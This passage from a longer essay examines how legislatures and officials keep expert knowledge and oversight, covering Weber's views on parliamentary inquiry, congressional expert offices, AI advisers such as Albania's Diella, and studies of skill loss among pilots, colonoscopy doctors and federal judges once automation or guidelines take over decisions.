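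Weber also saw that openness has drawbacks. During the war, the Reichstag's main committee discussed submarine policy in front of so many people that confidential details reached the newspapers. For military and diplomatic questions, he wanted small committees required to keep their discussions confidential.

Germany's 1919 constitution let a fifth of the Reichstag demand an inquiry. But a legal power to question someone may achieve little, as an inquiry that year showed. A parliamentary committee used its power to compel attendance to summon Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg to explain Germany's defeat. He ignored its questions and read out a statement claiming that the army had been stabbed in the back. The committee couldn't make him answer because he was a national hero.

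### How a non-expert comes to know

The Finnish political scientist Kari Palonen thinks these remedies amount to a "parliamentary theory of knowledge". Palonen (2018), in *Submitting "Alternative Facts" to Debate*, connects them with Weber's 1904 essay on objectivity, which holds that people always know social life from some particular point of view. If that is so, objectivity comes from a fair procedure in which people with opposing views examine each other's claims, not from having no viewpoint. Palonen takes the debates at Westminster to be Weber's model for this procedure.

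On this theory, a non-expert doesn't have to know as much as the official, but she needs somebody who can dispute what he says, and then she has to compare the strengths and weaknesses of the two accounts. Palonen's example is the argument over how many people attended Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. Someone who has never counted a crowd can still ask whom each side included, how it made its estimate and what its method might miss. Palonen's *Max Weber, Parliamentarism and the Rhetorical Culture of Politics* (2004) had already extended the idea of parliamentarism to a whole political culture of arguing for and against.

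Members of parliament face the same problem as jurors, since both sides may have answers that sound equally good. They have some advantages over jurors, because they can call their own witnesses, demand more documents and return to the subject next year, when they may be able to see whose forecast was right. But unlike jurors, they belong to parties, and a member who already knows how she will vote may listen to both experts only to find out which one to quote.

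Palonen also holds that debate about facts should never end permanently, even though parliaments have to vote. Keeping the debate open after a vote works for a tax, because a later parliament can repeal it. But if members choose a flood wall that is too low, they may learn who was right only when the town floods.

### The experts Congress hired and dismissed

The US Congress went further than Weber's proposals and hired its own experts. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) opened in 1975 and gave members estimates that didn't come from the president's officials. In 1994 President Clinton's administration said its health reform would reduce the deficit by nearly $60 billion over six years. The CBO, working for a Congress that Clinton's own party controlled, estimated that the reform would increase the deficit by more than $70 billion. Members couldn't have produced either figure themselves,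 but they could ask both teams of economists to explain the difference.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, did similar work on science. In 1988 it reported on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, and warned of a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically in its first wartime use. Very few members of Congress could have judged its software for themselves.

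A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995, saving about $20 million a year, and cut House committee staff by about a third. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the office had lasted so long by staying neutral between the parties. Neutrality may also have left it with few members of Congress who would fight to keep it.

Weber's remedies assume that a parliament wants to be informed, but the majority in Congress chose to know less. This supports his view that a minority should hold the right of inquiry. Congress left its expert staff dependent on whichever party won the next election.

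Nobody knows what the missing reports would have said, so we can't easily tell how much worse Congress's decisions became. American states allow a rough comparison. In a 2014 study, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that legislatures with less time and fewer staff relied more on bills drafted by the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together conservative legislators and businesses. These states may differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that hiring staff would end the reliance. But the result fits Weber's observation that only private businesses know their field better than officials do, because a mistake can ruin them. Legislators without their own experts are likely to hear from the people who have the most to gain.

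Having expert staff doesn't guarantee access to official information. Kevin Page, Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, had economists with specialist knowledge, but departments withheld details of planned spending cuts. He went to court in 2012, and the court dismissed his case the next year.

### Control through budgets and appointments

A legislature can also control officials by cutting an agency's budget or replacing its head, neither of which requires much understanding of the agency's work. Weingast and Moran used this to explain why the Federal Trade Commission followed the leanings of senators who rarely questioned it.

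Weber thought modern monarchs had far more power over their officials than feudal lords had, because someone was always waiting for promotion and an official without private wealth couldn't risk his job. He also called control of the budget parliament's decisive weapon. But he thought a parliament that could only refuse money remained an outsider and got only the minimum of information.

Both methods also need some knowledge to work well. A legislature has to know which agency deserves a cut, and the cut may stop good work as well as bad. Weber noticed that laypeople electing someone to an expert post can judge his ability only after he has served, and a legislature appointing a new agency head has the same problem. Budgets and appointments therefore work best when voters can see the results, as with a late train or an unpopular tax. They work much less well when the damage takes twenty years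 to appear or is recorded only in the agency's own files.

### AI advisers without careers

Politicians now take advice from software too. In 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion, according to Telegraf.news' *Премьер-министра Швеции обвинили в том, что он «поддался ИИ-психозу»*. He might ask what others had done, or whether the government should do the opposite.

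Albania seemed to go much further that September. Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that Diella, an AI system with the title of minister, would manage and award all public tenders. Verfassungsblog (2026) suggests this might appeal to Albania because weak administration is an obstacle to its joining the EU and such tools could reduce bottlenecks. But the government had delegated less than the title of minister implied. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* points out that Diella would not handle procurement alone. A later, undated government announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, still described AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn.

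**Secrecy.** A chatbot has no reason to withhold facts to protect its position in a department, and its advice can be easier to obtain than a civil servant's. The British government at first refused to release the ChatGPT conversations Peter Kyle had held as technology secretary, but later did so, according to Zimo's *Britanski državni tajnik za tehnologiju koristi ChatGPT za nešto puno ozbiljnije*. Kyle had asked why smaller firms were slow to adopt AI, and had sought help with his media strategy. The transcripts show what ChatGPT answered but not why, and its maker may keep the training data and instructions private. Weber thought secrets were safer in a company's books than in a government's files, and an inquiry into an AI adviser would need access to the records of both the company and the government.

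Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said that Diella "has no personal interests". That is probably true, and Weber could never have said it of an official with a career to think about. But the people who build and configure the system have interests, and they can influence who wins tenders. 24 Orë's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by the investigative journalists of OCCRP that the agency behind Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, though an investigation doesn't establish guilt. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. Even if both accounts are wrong, Albanians still need to know who sets the system's criteria. The Swedish critic Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, similarly objected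 that Kristersson's chatbots reflect their creators' views.

Weber's officials stay in office after their political masters leave. Bismarck had made his fellow ministers entirely dependent on him, and was surprised when they carried on calmly after he resigned. A minister can quickly drop a chatbot, at least until his department has built its work around it. But companies also replace their models, so he may lose one just as he has learned when to trust it. The new model may be better, but it has no track record on his department's questions.

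The royal councils disappeared because they were slow, and AI increases the pressure for speed. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports the British government's claim that its tool Consult sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business, though the government expects its officials to use AI. A spokesperson said that ministers steer the work and make the final decisions. This could widen the gap Weber saw between minister and official, because officials can produce analysis faster while the minister has no more time to question it.

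Kristersson could check his advisers with a chatbot, without the council of specialists that Weber's ruler needed. This is the clearest improvement on Weber's situation, but it helps much more with specialist knowledge than with official information. Kristersson's spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the tools. A chatbot could therefore tell him that a defence plan was unusual, but it couldn't tell him if the army had only half the ammunition the plan assumed.

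The second opinion may not be independent either. If officials drafted their advice with the same model, the model's agreement adds little, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who follow one another. Politicians may not know when this happens. LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs after aide spotted using AI* reports that a speechwriter for the British prime minister asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft, though apparently nobody used its suggestions.

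### Who supplies parliament's machines

Albania also plans to give AI assistants to members of parliament. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, the government expects 83 assistants to be working by the end of 2026. They would record sessions, brief members on debates they had missed, suggest replies and draw on knowledge of EU law. Weber wanted members to have staff and every means of getting information, so he might have welcomed this in principle.

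But if the government supplies the assistants, members who rely on them to check the government are like Weber's absolute monarch, who depended on officials for information about officials. The number of assistants also matches the 83 of 140 seats that Rama's Socialist Party won in 2025, so the opposition, which has the strongest motive to investigate, may get none. A member who reads a summary of a missed session also gets the conclusions without the practice in questioning officials that Weber thought made politicians competent.

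Software is in one respect much easier to examine than an official. An inquiry could submit the same bid to Diella a thousand times under different company names and see whether the result changed. No official would review the same bid that many times, and he would soon notice what the test was for. But nobody can put a program under oath or punish it for lying, so the inquiry would also have to summon the people who built it and chose its criteria.

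By late 2026 Rama had announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he promises that people will be able to audit the process manually, and he expects losing bidders to check every page. This is a real concession to Weber's demand for open files. Losing bidders know what a road should cost and have a strong reason to look. But if the companies have agreed in advance who will win, the losers won't complain, and someone in the ministry or parliament will need to know how to read a tender.

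## Does skill last when someone else makes the decision?

An official who spent years reading tenders may no longer read them well once software has been awarding the contracts for a while. That would fit the claim that competence decays without authority, but she has lost more than authority. Most work involves carrying out the task, choosing what to do, and answering for the result, and these roles can be split. In a company car, for example, one person may steer while a passenger with the map chooses the turns and the company pays for any damage. When software takes over the tenders, the official gives up all three roles at once.

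An employer would want to know whether skill depends on carrying out the task, on choosing, or on answering for the choice. If it depends on carrying out the task, the official could keep hers by reading tenders while someone else picks the winner. Otherwise, that practice might not be enough.

### Choosing the turns and turning the wheel

Navigation experiments come closest to isolating the effect of choice. In *Comparing decision-making and control for learning a virtual environment*, Bakdash, Linkenauger and Proffitt (2008) had people learn the layout of a virtual city. One group chose the route and steered, another only chose the route, and a third only steered. Those who only chose learned the city about as well as those who did both, while those who only steered did much worse. Participants weren't held responsible for wrong turns, so the experiment didn't test the effect of responsibility.

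Bakdash (2020) gives a likely reason in *Guided Navigation Impairs Spatial Knowledge*. A driver can follow directions from a GPS device or a passenger without a detailed picture of the place. If office work resembles driving, a manager who makes the decisions would keep her knowledge of the business, while the subordinate who carries them out would slowly lose his.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Chrastil and Warren (2013) studied survey knowledge, a map-like sense of the distances and directions between places. Sensory information from the legs during walking contributed to this knowledge, but deciding where to go had no effect in any condition. In *Motoric Engagement, But Not Decision-making, During Encoding Influences Route Memory* (2024), participants had to retrace an exact route through a virtual environment. People who had controlled their own movement, even while following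 a navigation aid's directions, remembered the route better than people who had only watched.

These results may not conflict as much as they seem to. In a further experiment, Chrastil and Warren tested the idea that each part of active exploring teaches a different kind of spatial knowledge. Someone retracing a route needs to remember their movements, which they can learn while following orders. Choosing may matter more for work that consists of choosing, such as deciding which of six bids to accept, but that is only a conjecture. A bigger obstacle to applying any of this to the official is that the people in these experiments were all learning a new place, while she already knows how to read a tender. Forgetting may not follow the same rules as learning.

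### When the adviser stops working

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people whose automated adviser failed after they had been relying on it. The adviser was an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and people used it for a navigation task with varying amounts of control over what it did. Carrying out the decisions was a minor part of the task, so people lost control mainly over the choice itself, to different degrees.

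When the program failed, people who understood the situation poorly took longer to make decisions themselves. How much control they had kept strongly affected how well they understood it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of poor understanding was that people had switched from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

This is good evidence that watching prepares people less well to take over than deciding does, but it isn't evidence that they have lost skill. A passenger who has been looking at her phone needs a moment to work out where she is before she can give directions, even if she reads maps well. A delay like that can be fatal for a pilot, but an official who takes back a tender from failed software usually has time to reread the file.

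### Trainee doctors and the supervisor on the ward

Hospitals train doctors by letting them decide more as they gain experience, so a supervisor who stays too close might slow their learning. Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors*, tested closer supervision at a large American teaching hospital over nine months. Each of 22 senior doctors supervised trainees in two ways, in random order. They either joined the trainees' rounds of patients already on the ward or stayed away but were available if needed. The trainees carried out the work either way, but made fewer of the decisions when a senior doctor was there.

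First-year trainees spoke for 55 minutes during rounds with a senior doctor present and 64 minutes without one. The share who felt autonomous fell from 91% to 72% when a senior doctor was present, and among the more experienced trainees it fell from 97% to 58%. The senior doctors thought care was better when they took part. The error rate was 15% lower under closer supervision (91 errors per 1,000 patient-days, against 108), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

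In a summary for hospital doctors, Ciarkowski concludes that having the supervisor on rounds does not improve patient safety. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Ciarkowski also points out that the trial took place at a single hospital whose training programme stresses autonomy, so trainees elsewhere might mind a supervisor less.

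The trial shows that trainees take less part in the discussion when a supervisor is present, but Finn and colleagues didn't test whether those trainees became worse doctors. A trainee can feel less autonomous and still learn a great deal from watching how a senior colleague thinks.

Another way to protect trainees' choices is to delay the supervisor. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* is a retrospective study of records from three hospitals in Taiwan. When trainees had between 30 minutes and two hours alone with a case, patients were no more likely to die within a week or return within three days than when the supervisor arrived sooner. After two hours, returns and costs went up. But these times were not assigned at random. Supervisors gave trainees less freedom with the most and least urgent patients, so the results may partly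 reflect good judgment about which cases to leave to trainees.

### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because they lost practice but kept their authority. A flight computer now tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from one point on the route to the next. The pilots still programme the route, may switch the computer off, and are responsible for the flight.

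In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took the automation away piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time.

| Skill | Pilots who still practised it at least sometimes | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Flying by hand from the basic instruments** | 2 of 16 | Missed 13 of 144 course, speed and height targets on arrival |
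| **Navigating without the flight computer** | 0 of 16 | 15 pilots made at least one significant error |
| **Recognising faulty instruments** | 7 of 16 | 12 pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned height |

Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had mostly kept their hand skills but not the thinking that goes with them. The pilots could still tune the old navigation radios, so they hadn't forgotten the procedures, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Seven misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Hardly any had recently practised either basic hand-flying or old-style navigation, so the kind of skill probably explains the difference. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe found the same difference in pilots who had stopped flying for four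 months.

The finding on hand skills is less certain than it sounds. With the autopilot on, the same pilots missed only 5 of the 144 targets on arrival. The difference from hand flying wasn't statistically significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 16. The finding on radio navigation is also uncertain, because nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation. They all remembered plenty of training in radio navigation, but some may never have been very good at it.

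Still, these pilots had kept their authority throughout their careers, and nearly all of them navigated badly without the computer. The right to switch a machine off doesn't seem to be enough to maintain the skill of working without it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Much of the recent worry about AI and deskilling goes back to four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

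*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before AI software was introduced with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the software arrived** | 795 | 28.4% |
| **Afterwards, with the software off** | 648 | 22.4% |
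| **Afterwards, with the software on** | 734 | 25.3% |

On days without the software, the detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before the software was introduced, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The software had taken over only part of one task, searching the screen, and only on some days. The doctors still decided what to remove and answered for what they missed, so if they really got worse, keeping that authority wasn't enough to preserve their skill.

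It is far from certain that the doctors lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study, and notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the decline. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. But in January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

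The last row of the table doesn't fit easily with the deskilling explanation. Randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points on average, yet these doctors found slightly less with the software on than they had before they had it. They may have become worse at searching even with help, or something else about that winter may have lowered detection whether the software was on or off.

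Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' abilities were unlikely to drift for unrelated reasons in so short a period, but the same reasoning counts against deskilling. The doctors hadn't lost much practice either. They did 648 colonoscopies without the software in the second period, not counting the first 100 at each clinic after it arrived, which the researchers excluded. If the software did affect these doctors, it probably changed how they searched rather than making them forget how to search.

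In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest calling the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may put more effort into other parts of the examination, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues don't think this is harmful as long as doctors can still cope when the software fails or misleads them. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying on the same pages, describe their work as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a definitive answer.

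### Later studies of colonoscopy

Studies since then have mostly been reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years, with the software in half of the examination rooms. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained or improved them, and those who had started with low ones stayed about the same. Three years is a much better test of lasting skill than three months. But the same doctors worked in both kinds of room, so it is hard to separate the software's direct help from what they learned by using it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the group says that the deskilling studies differ too much in length, patients and methods to support a firm conclusion.

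*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes a prospective trial in Norway that measured how often doctors with different levels of experience found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger. A 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy*, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent, contrasting an observational study that suggested a decline with a prospective trial that found doctors' skills neither improved nor got worse.

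Budzyń and colleagues also raised the possibility that trials that switch the software on and off for the same doctors exaggerate its benefits, because doctors who are used to AI may get worse without it. Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, avoided much of this problem by giving the software to randomly selected hospitals for American veterans and comparing them with hospitals that did not get it. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, detection rose by 4 points at hospitals that adopted the software and fell slightly at those that did not. At least some of the benefit therefore seems real, since doctors at the hospitals without the software had nothing to become dependent on.

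### Feedback, attention and motivation

There are several explanations for why a person might lose a skill when she stops making the decisions, and they call for different remedies.

One possible explanation is feedback. A driver who picks the wrong turn finds out a few minutes later and remembers, while one who was only following directions can blame the passenger. This fits what happened in Bakdash's virtual city, but the experiment didn't measure feedback. It also suggests that authority may do little for a skill when mistakes stay hidden. For example, a colonoscopy doctor gets a laboratory report on every growth she removes but may never hear about one she missed.

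The evidence for attention is stronger. Endsley and Kiris found that people who kept less control lost track of the situation. Casner and colleagues asked their pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when it wasn't. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. These pilots may have stopped following the flight years ago and lost the habit, or they may have been bored or tired that day, which would also have made them daydream more and fly worse. The study can't separate these two explanations.

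Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment which found that doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was on. Two of the letter writers, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, think such doctors are waiting for the software to mark something when they should be searching. A doctor who kept that habit when working without the software would miss things, even though she still knew what an adenoma looks like.

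Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors got worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected help from software. But the Polish doctors could see whether the software was on. Economic models of effort predict that people will take less care while a good adviser is helping them. With the software off, these doctors had no adviser, so a rational doctor would have gone back to searching as hard as before.

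### Working without the machine on purpose

The most popular remedy is scheduled practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend the same for trainees, who might otherwise never learn to search on their own.

This is sensible, but the Polish clinics were in effect already doing it. Nearly half of the colonoscopies counted after the software arrived (648 of 1,382) took place with it switched off. If the decline was real, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. Okumura's doctors also divided their time between rooms with and without the software, and their unaided detection didn't decline. To find out whether the schedule helps, a study would have to compare doctors who regularly work without AI with doctors who always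 use it, testing both groups unaided.

The type of practice probably matters as much as the amount. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off but kept on the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps a pilot's instrument-reading skills sharp, because the pilot only has to follow the display. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument faults in their airline's training did no better than the rest on any of the three simulator faults. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar faults, so pilots learn those rather than how to diagnose a new one. If they are right, an official who wants to keep the ability to judge tenders should practise on unfamiliar ones, with the software's ranking hidden.

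American aviation rules already allow for the difference between hand skills and thinking. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still take off alone in clear weather, but is not allowed to fly on instruments after six months without flying. Like the rule on reading mammograms, these rules count only recent practice.

An employer could also leave more of the choosing to people. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a range of arrangements between full human control and full automation, which designers have proposed to keep operators involved. Telling people to watch the machine more closely is the cheapest option and probably the least effective. Casner and colleagues say people may not be able to get much better at this, because they find it so hard to concentrate on a system that seldom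 fails.

### What responsibility adds to practice

The evidence that skill decays without practice is stronger than the evidence that it decays without authority, at least for skills that involve keeping track of a situation. Casner's pilots had authority without practice, and their navigation skills still declined. None of these studies followed people over several years as they kept doing the work after someone else took over the decision, and none changed only who had to answer for the result.

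Responsibility may still help preserve skill, because a person who will get the blame has a reason to pay attention, and attention is the mechanism with the most evidence behind it. But responsibility doesn't guarantee attention. The pilots' minds wandered even while researchers were grading them, though they might have concentrated harder if they had been responsible for 400 passengers.

People in charge can also arrange their own practice. A pilot whose airline allows it can switch off the autopilot on a quiet approach, and a senior official can read the bids for a road before she looks at the software's ranking. An official who no longer decides may not receive the bids. She is also less likely to hear how the finished road turned out and learn from it.

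Her employer could give some of this back without returning the decision, by sending her a sample of tenders, asking her to record her choice, and telling her later how the contracts turned out. She might take less care, knowing that her choice changed nothing. If two officials read the same tenders and heard the same results, but only one made the awards, any difference between their skills after five years would show what responsibility adds. That difference would probably be smaller than the one between either of them and a colleague who had stopped reading tenders.

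## Professions and agencies that lost their discretion

An organisation can lose a skill even if nobody forgets anything. If a tenth of an agency's experts leave each year and the newcomers don't bother to learn the subject, more than half the expertise will be gone in seven years. So when a profession or an agency loses the right to decide, its competence depends on who still finds the subject worth learning, who stays and who applies for the job. Experiments on pilots and trainee doctors can't measure this effect, because their participants have already chosen the work.

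### Federal judges and the sentencing guidelines

Before 1987, American federal judges could impose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and appeals courts rarely interfered. When researchers gave judges identical case files, one judge chose three years for a defendant and another chose twenty. Congress set up a commission to write guidelines, which applied to offences committed after 1 November 1987. The judge gave each offence one of 43 levels (kidnapping started at 32, trespass at 4) and put the defendant in one of six categories based on his criminal record. The level and category together set a sentencing range, with the top six months or 25% above the bottom, whichever was greater. A judge who went outside the range had to justify it to an appeals court.

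The Supreme Court gave federal judges back much of their sentencing discretion in *United States v. Booker* (2005). It held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Judges still had to calculate the guideline range but no longer had to follow it. In two rulings in December 2007, the Court told appeals courts to defer more to trial judges' sentences.

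*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) uses data from courthouses that assign cases to judges at random, so differences in the judges' cases can't explain why one judge is harsher than another. The table shows how much longer a defendant's sentence was under a judge harsher than about five in six of her colleagues than under an average judge. *Booker* left in place mandatory minimums, which are sentence floors that Congress sets for certain crimes.

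| Period | All prison sentences | Cases without a mandatory minimum |
|---|---|---|
| **Guidelines binding, 2000 to April 2003** | 2.6 months | 1.6 months |
| **Guidelines binding, departures harder, to January 2005** | 4.0 months | 3.2 months |
| **Guidelines advisory, to late 2007** | 4.7 months | 2.4 months |
| **Guidelines advisory, appeals courts more deferential, to 2009** | 5.3 months | 3.3 months |

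Yang's main finding is that the differences between judges doubled. But half of the increase came before *Booker*, when Congress had just made departures harder, and in cases without a mandatory minimum almost all of the increase came before *Booker*, so renewed discretion can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is clearer on how often judges went below the range on their own initiative, because judges differed least on this when departures were hardest and most after 2007.

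Judges who joined the bench after *Booker*, and so had never worked under binding guidelines, were about 5 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to sentence below the range without a request from prosecutors, and 2 points more likely to sentence above it. The difference in above-range sentences disappears in cases without a mandatory minimum. These differences alone don't show that the judges appointed earlier had forgotten how to sentence for themselves.

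Judges appointed before 1987 had once sentenced freely, so they are the ones who could have forgotten how. Over the whole period they were slightly less likely than their colleagues to go below the range, which might mean they no longer trusted their own judgment. However, Yang cites a 2011 study by Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach that found these judges more likely to depart. Departures aren't a sign of skill anyway, because the newest judges departed most and had the least practice at federal sentencing, and no later test shows which sentence was right.

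Yang suggests that the effect comes from habit, and that judges who had worked under binding guidelines stayed "anchored" to them. If so, the effect should probably be stronger in judges who had spent longer under the binding rules, but among judges appointed in those years, length of service made no clear difference to how often they sentenced below the guideline range. Perhaps the habit forms within a year or two and then stops growing.

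The older judges may also have agreed with the guidelines. In a 2010 survey, 75% of federal trial judges said the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3% preferred the mandatory one. Most evidently wanted the right to depart from the guidelines, but they could still have thought the recommended range was usually fair. Habit and agreement both fit Yang's results better than lost skill does, but her data can't show which one explains them.

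One rough check on the quality of sentencing is whether similar defendants of different races get similar sentences. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found that the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants was about 5.5 months wider among judges appointed after *Booker* than among their colleagues. When she accounted for George W. Bush having appointed all the new judges she could study, the difference fell to 4.4 months and could have been due to chance. Other researchers found no overall change in racial gaps after *Booker*, and the lawyers Baron-Evans and Kate Stith defend the advisory system as a success. But none of this suggests that the judges who relied least on the guidelines were the most skilled.

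### Why an official would bother to learn

Weber's ideal official is an expert who obeys even when he disagrees, a combination political scientists call neutral competence. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a mathematical model to show why this combination is hard to sustain.

In the model, a legislature employs an official for one or two terms. The official chooses a policy, x, and an unpredictable shock, ω, then affects the result:

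outcome = x + ω

The legislature wants an outcome of 0. It lets the official choose any policy between −D and D, so D measures his discretion. Before choosing, he can make a personal sacrifice to learn what the shock will be. Officials called "zealots" care about the outcome but want a somewhat different one than the legislature does. "Slackers" care only about their pay, and in the second term they could earn more elsewhere.

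Suppose the shock is equally likely to be +10 or −10, and the zealot wants an outcome of 3. (These figures are illustrative, not from the 2007 article.) If D is 0, the policy is always 0 and the outcome always misses the legislature's target by 10. Learning about the shock would be pointless, because the official couldn't change the policy in response.

If D is 10, a zealot who has studied the subject can offset the shock. When the shock is +10, he chooses −7, which gives him the 3 he wants. When the shock is −10, he would like to choose 13 but has to stop at 10, so the outcome is 0. On average, the legislature and the zealot each miss their own targets by 1.5 instead of 10.

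In Gailmard and Patty's "Slackers and Zealots", the legislature in effect rewards zealots, the officials who care about policy, for gaining expertise by giving them a say in it. Slackers don't care about policy, so this reward is worthless to them and they never gain expertise. An expert slacker would be the perfect neutral official, since he would have no aims of his own, but the model gives him no reason to become an expert. Gailmard and Patty conclude that the legislature can have "politicized competence or none at all".

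Job security also affects whether the zealot learns. If he loses the equivalent of 12 points by learning, one term isn't enough to justify it, because he gains only 8.5. Two terms would bring him 17, enough to make up for that loss and a pay cut worth up to 5, assuming that anyone who replaced him would know nothing. In April 2025 the Trump administration proposed removing job protection from about 50,000 federal employees whose work influences policy. The model implies that fewer people in such posts would then become experts, even if the administration never dismissed any of them.

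The result depends on the assumptions that officials and the legislature disagree at least a little, that the government can't pay extra for expertise, and that at least part of the skill is useful only in that job. If officials shared the legislature's aims, they would acquire the expertise and then do exactly what the legislature wanted. The model also leaves out pride in doing a job well, which Weber would have thought important.

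*Public Sector Personnel Economics* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) compares two bureaus of the US Treasury. One sold government bonds, and its staff learned skills that few private employers wanted. The other employed bank examiners, whose skills are worth a lot to banks. In 2011, 4.6% of the bond office's staff left government service, against 8.7% of the bank regulator's. Many of the regulator's departures came in the first ten years of service, when examiners take the professional examination that proves their ability. One year's figures from two bureaus are only an illustration, but they suggest that bank examiners would have a reason to learn even if they had no say over policy, because they could use their skills at a bank. The government might not keep them for long, though.

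### When presidents make policy centrally

*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) examines what happens when a president gives policymaking to his own staff. The staff and an agency official both work on proposals, and the president chooses between them. Like Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, the official works less hard when he expects the president to overrule him.

The official must then decide whether to help carry out a policy he dislikes. Resigning won't stop the policy, but it lets him avoid taking part. Officials with extreme views may stay and wait for a president from the other party, when having influence would benefit them a lot. Very moderate officials who broadly support the president may stay in the hope of softening his later policies. Many other moderates leave. After power has changed hands several times, the agency may have only extremists and slackers left,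 but each president can still gain in the short run by taking control.

Cameron and de Figueiredo cite two 2016 studies, one by Bolton and colleagues and one by Doherty and colleagues, as evidence that more civil servants leave after the presidency changes party. The increase is largest among senior staff and among those whose views differ most from the new president's. This supports the general idea that political disagreement drives officials out, but it fits less well with the prediction that extreme opponents wait for the next election. The studies counted departures and didn't measure whether the agencies became worse at their work.

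The cases that open the paper are hard to interpret for another reason. Several senior officials left the Environmental Protection Agency in 2017 as the Trump administration set about repealing environmental rules. Three of them had served for 33, 37 and 40 years, so they might well have retired soon under any president. Their departure could still have damaged the agency if nobody was ready to replace them.

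### Umpires who lost the final word

Tennis comes closer to separating authority from practice. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, could overrule it. Officials still called every ball without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they kept practicing even though they no longer had the final say.

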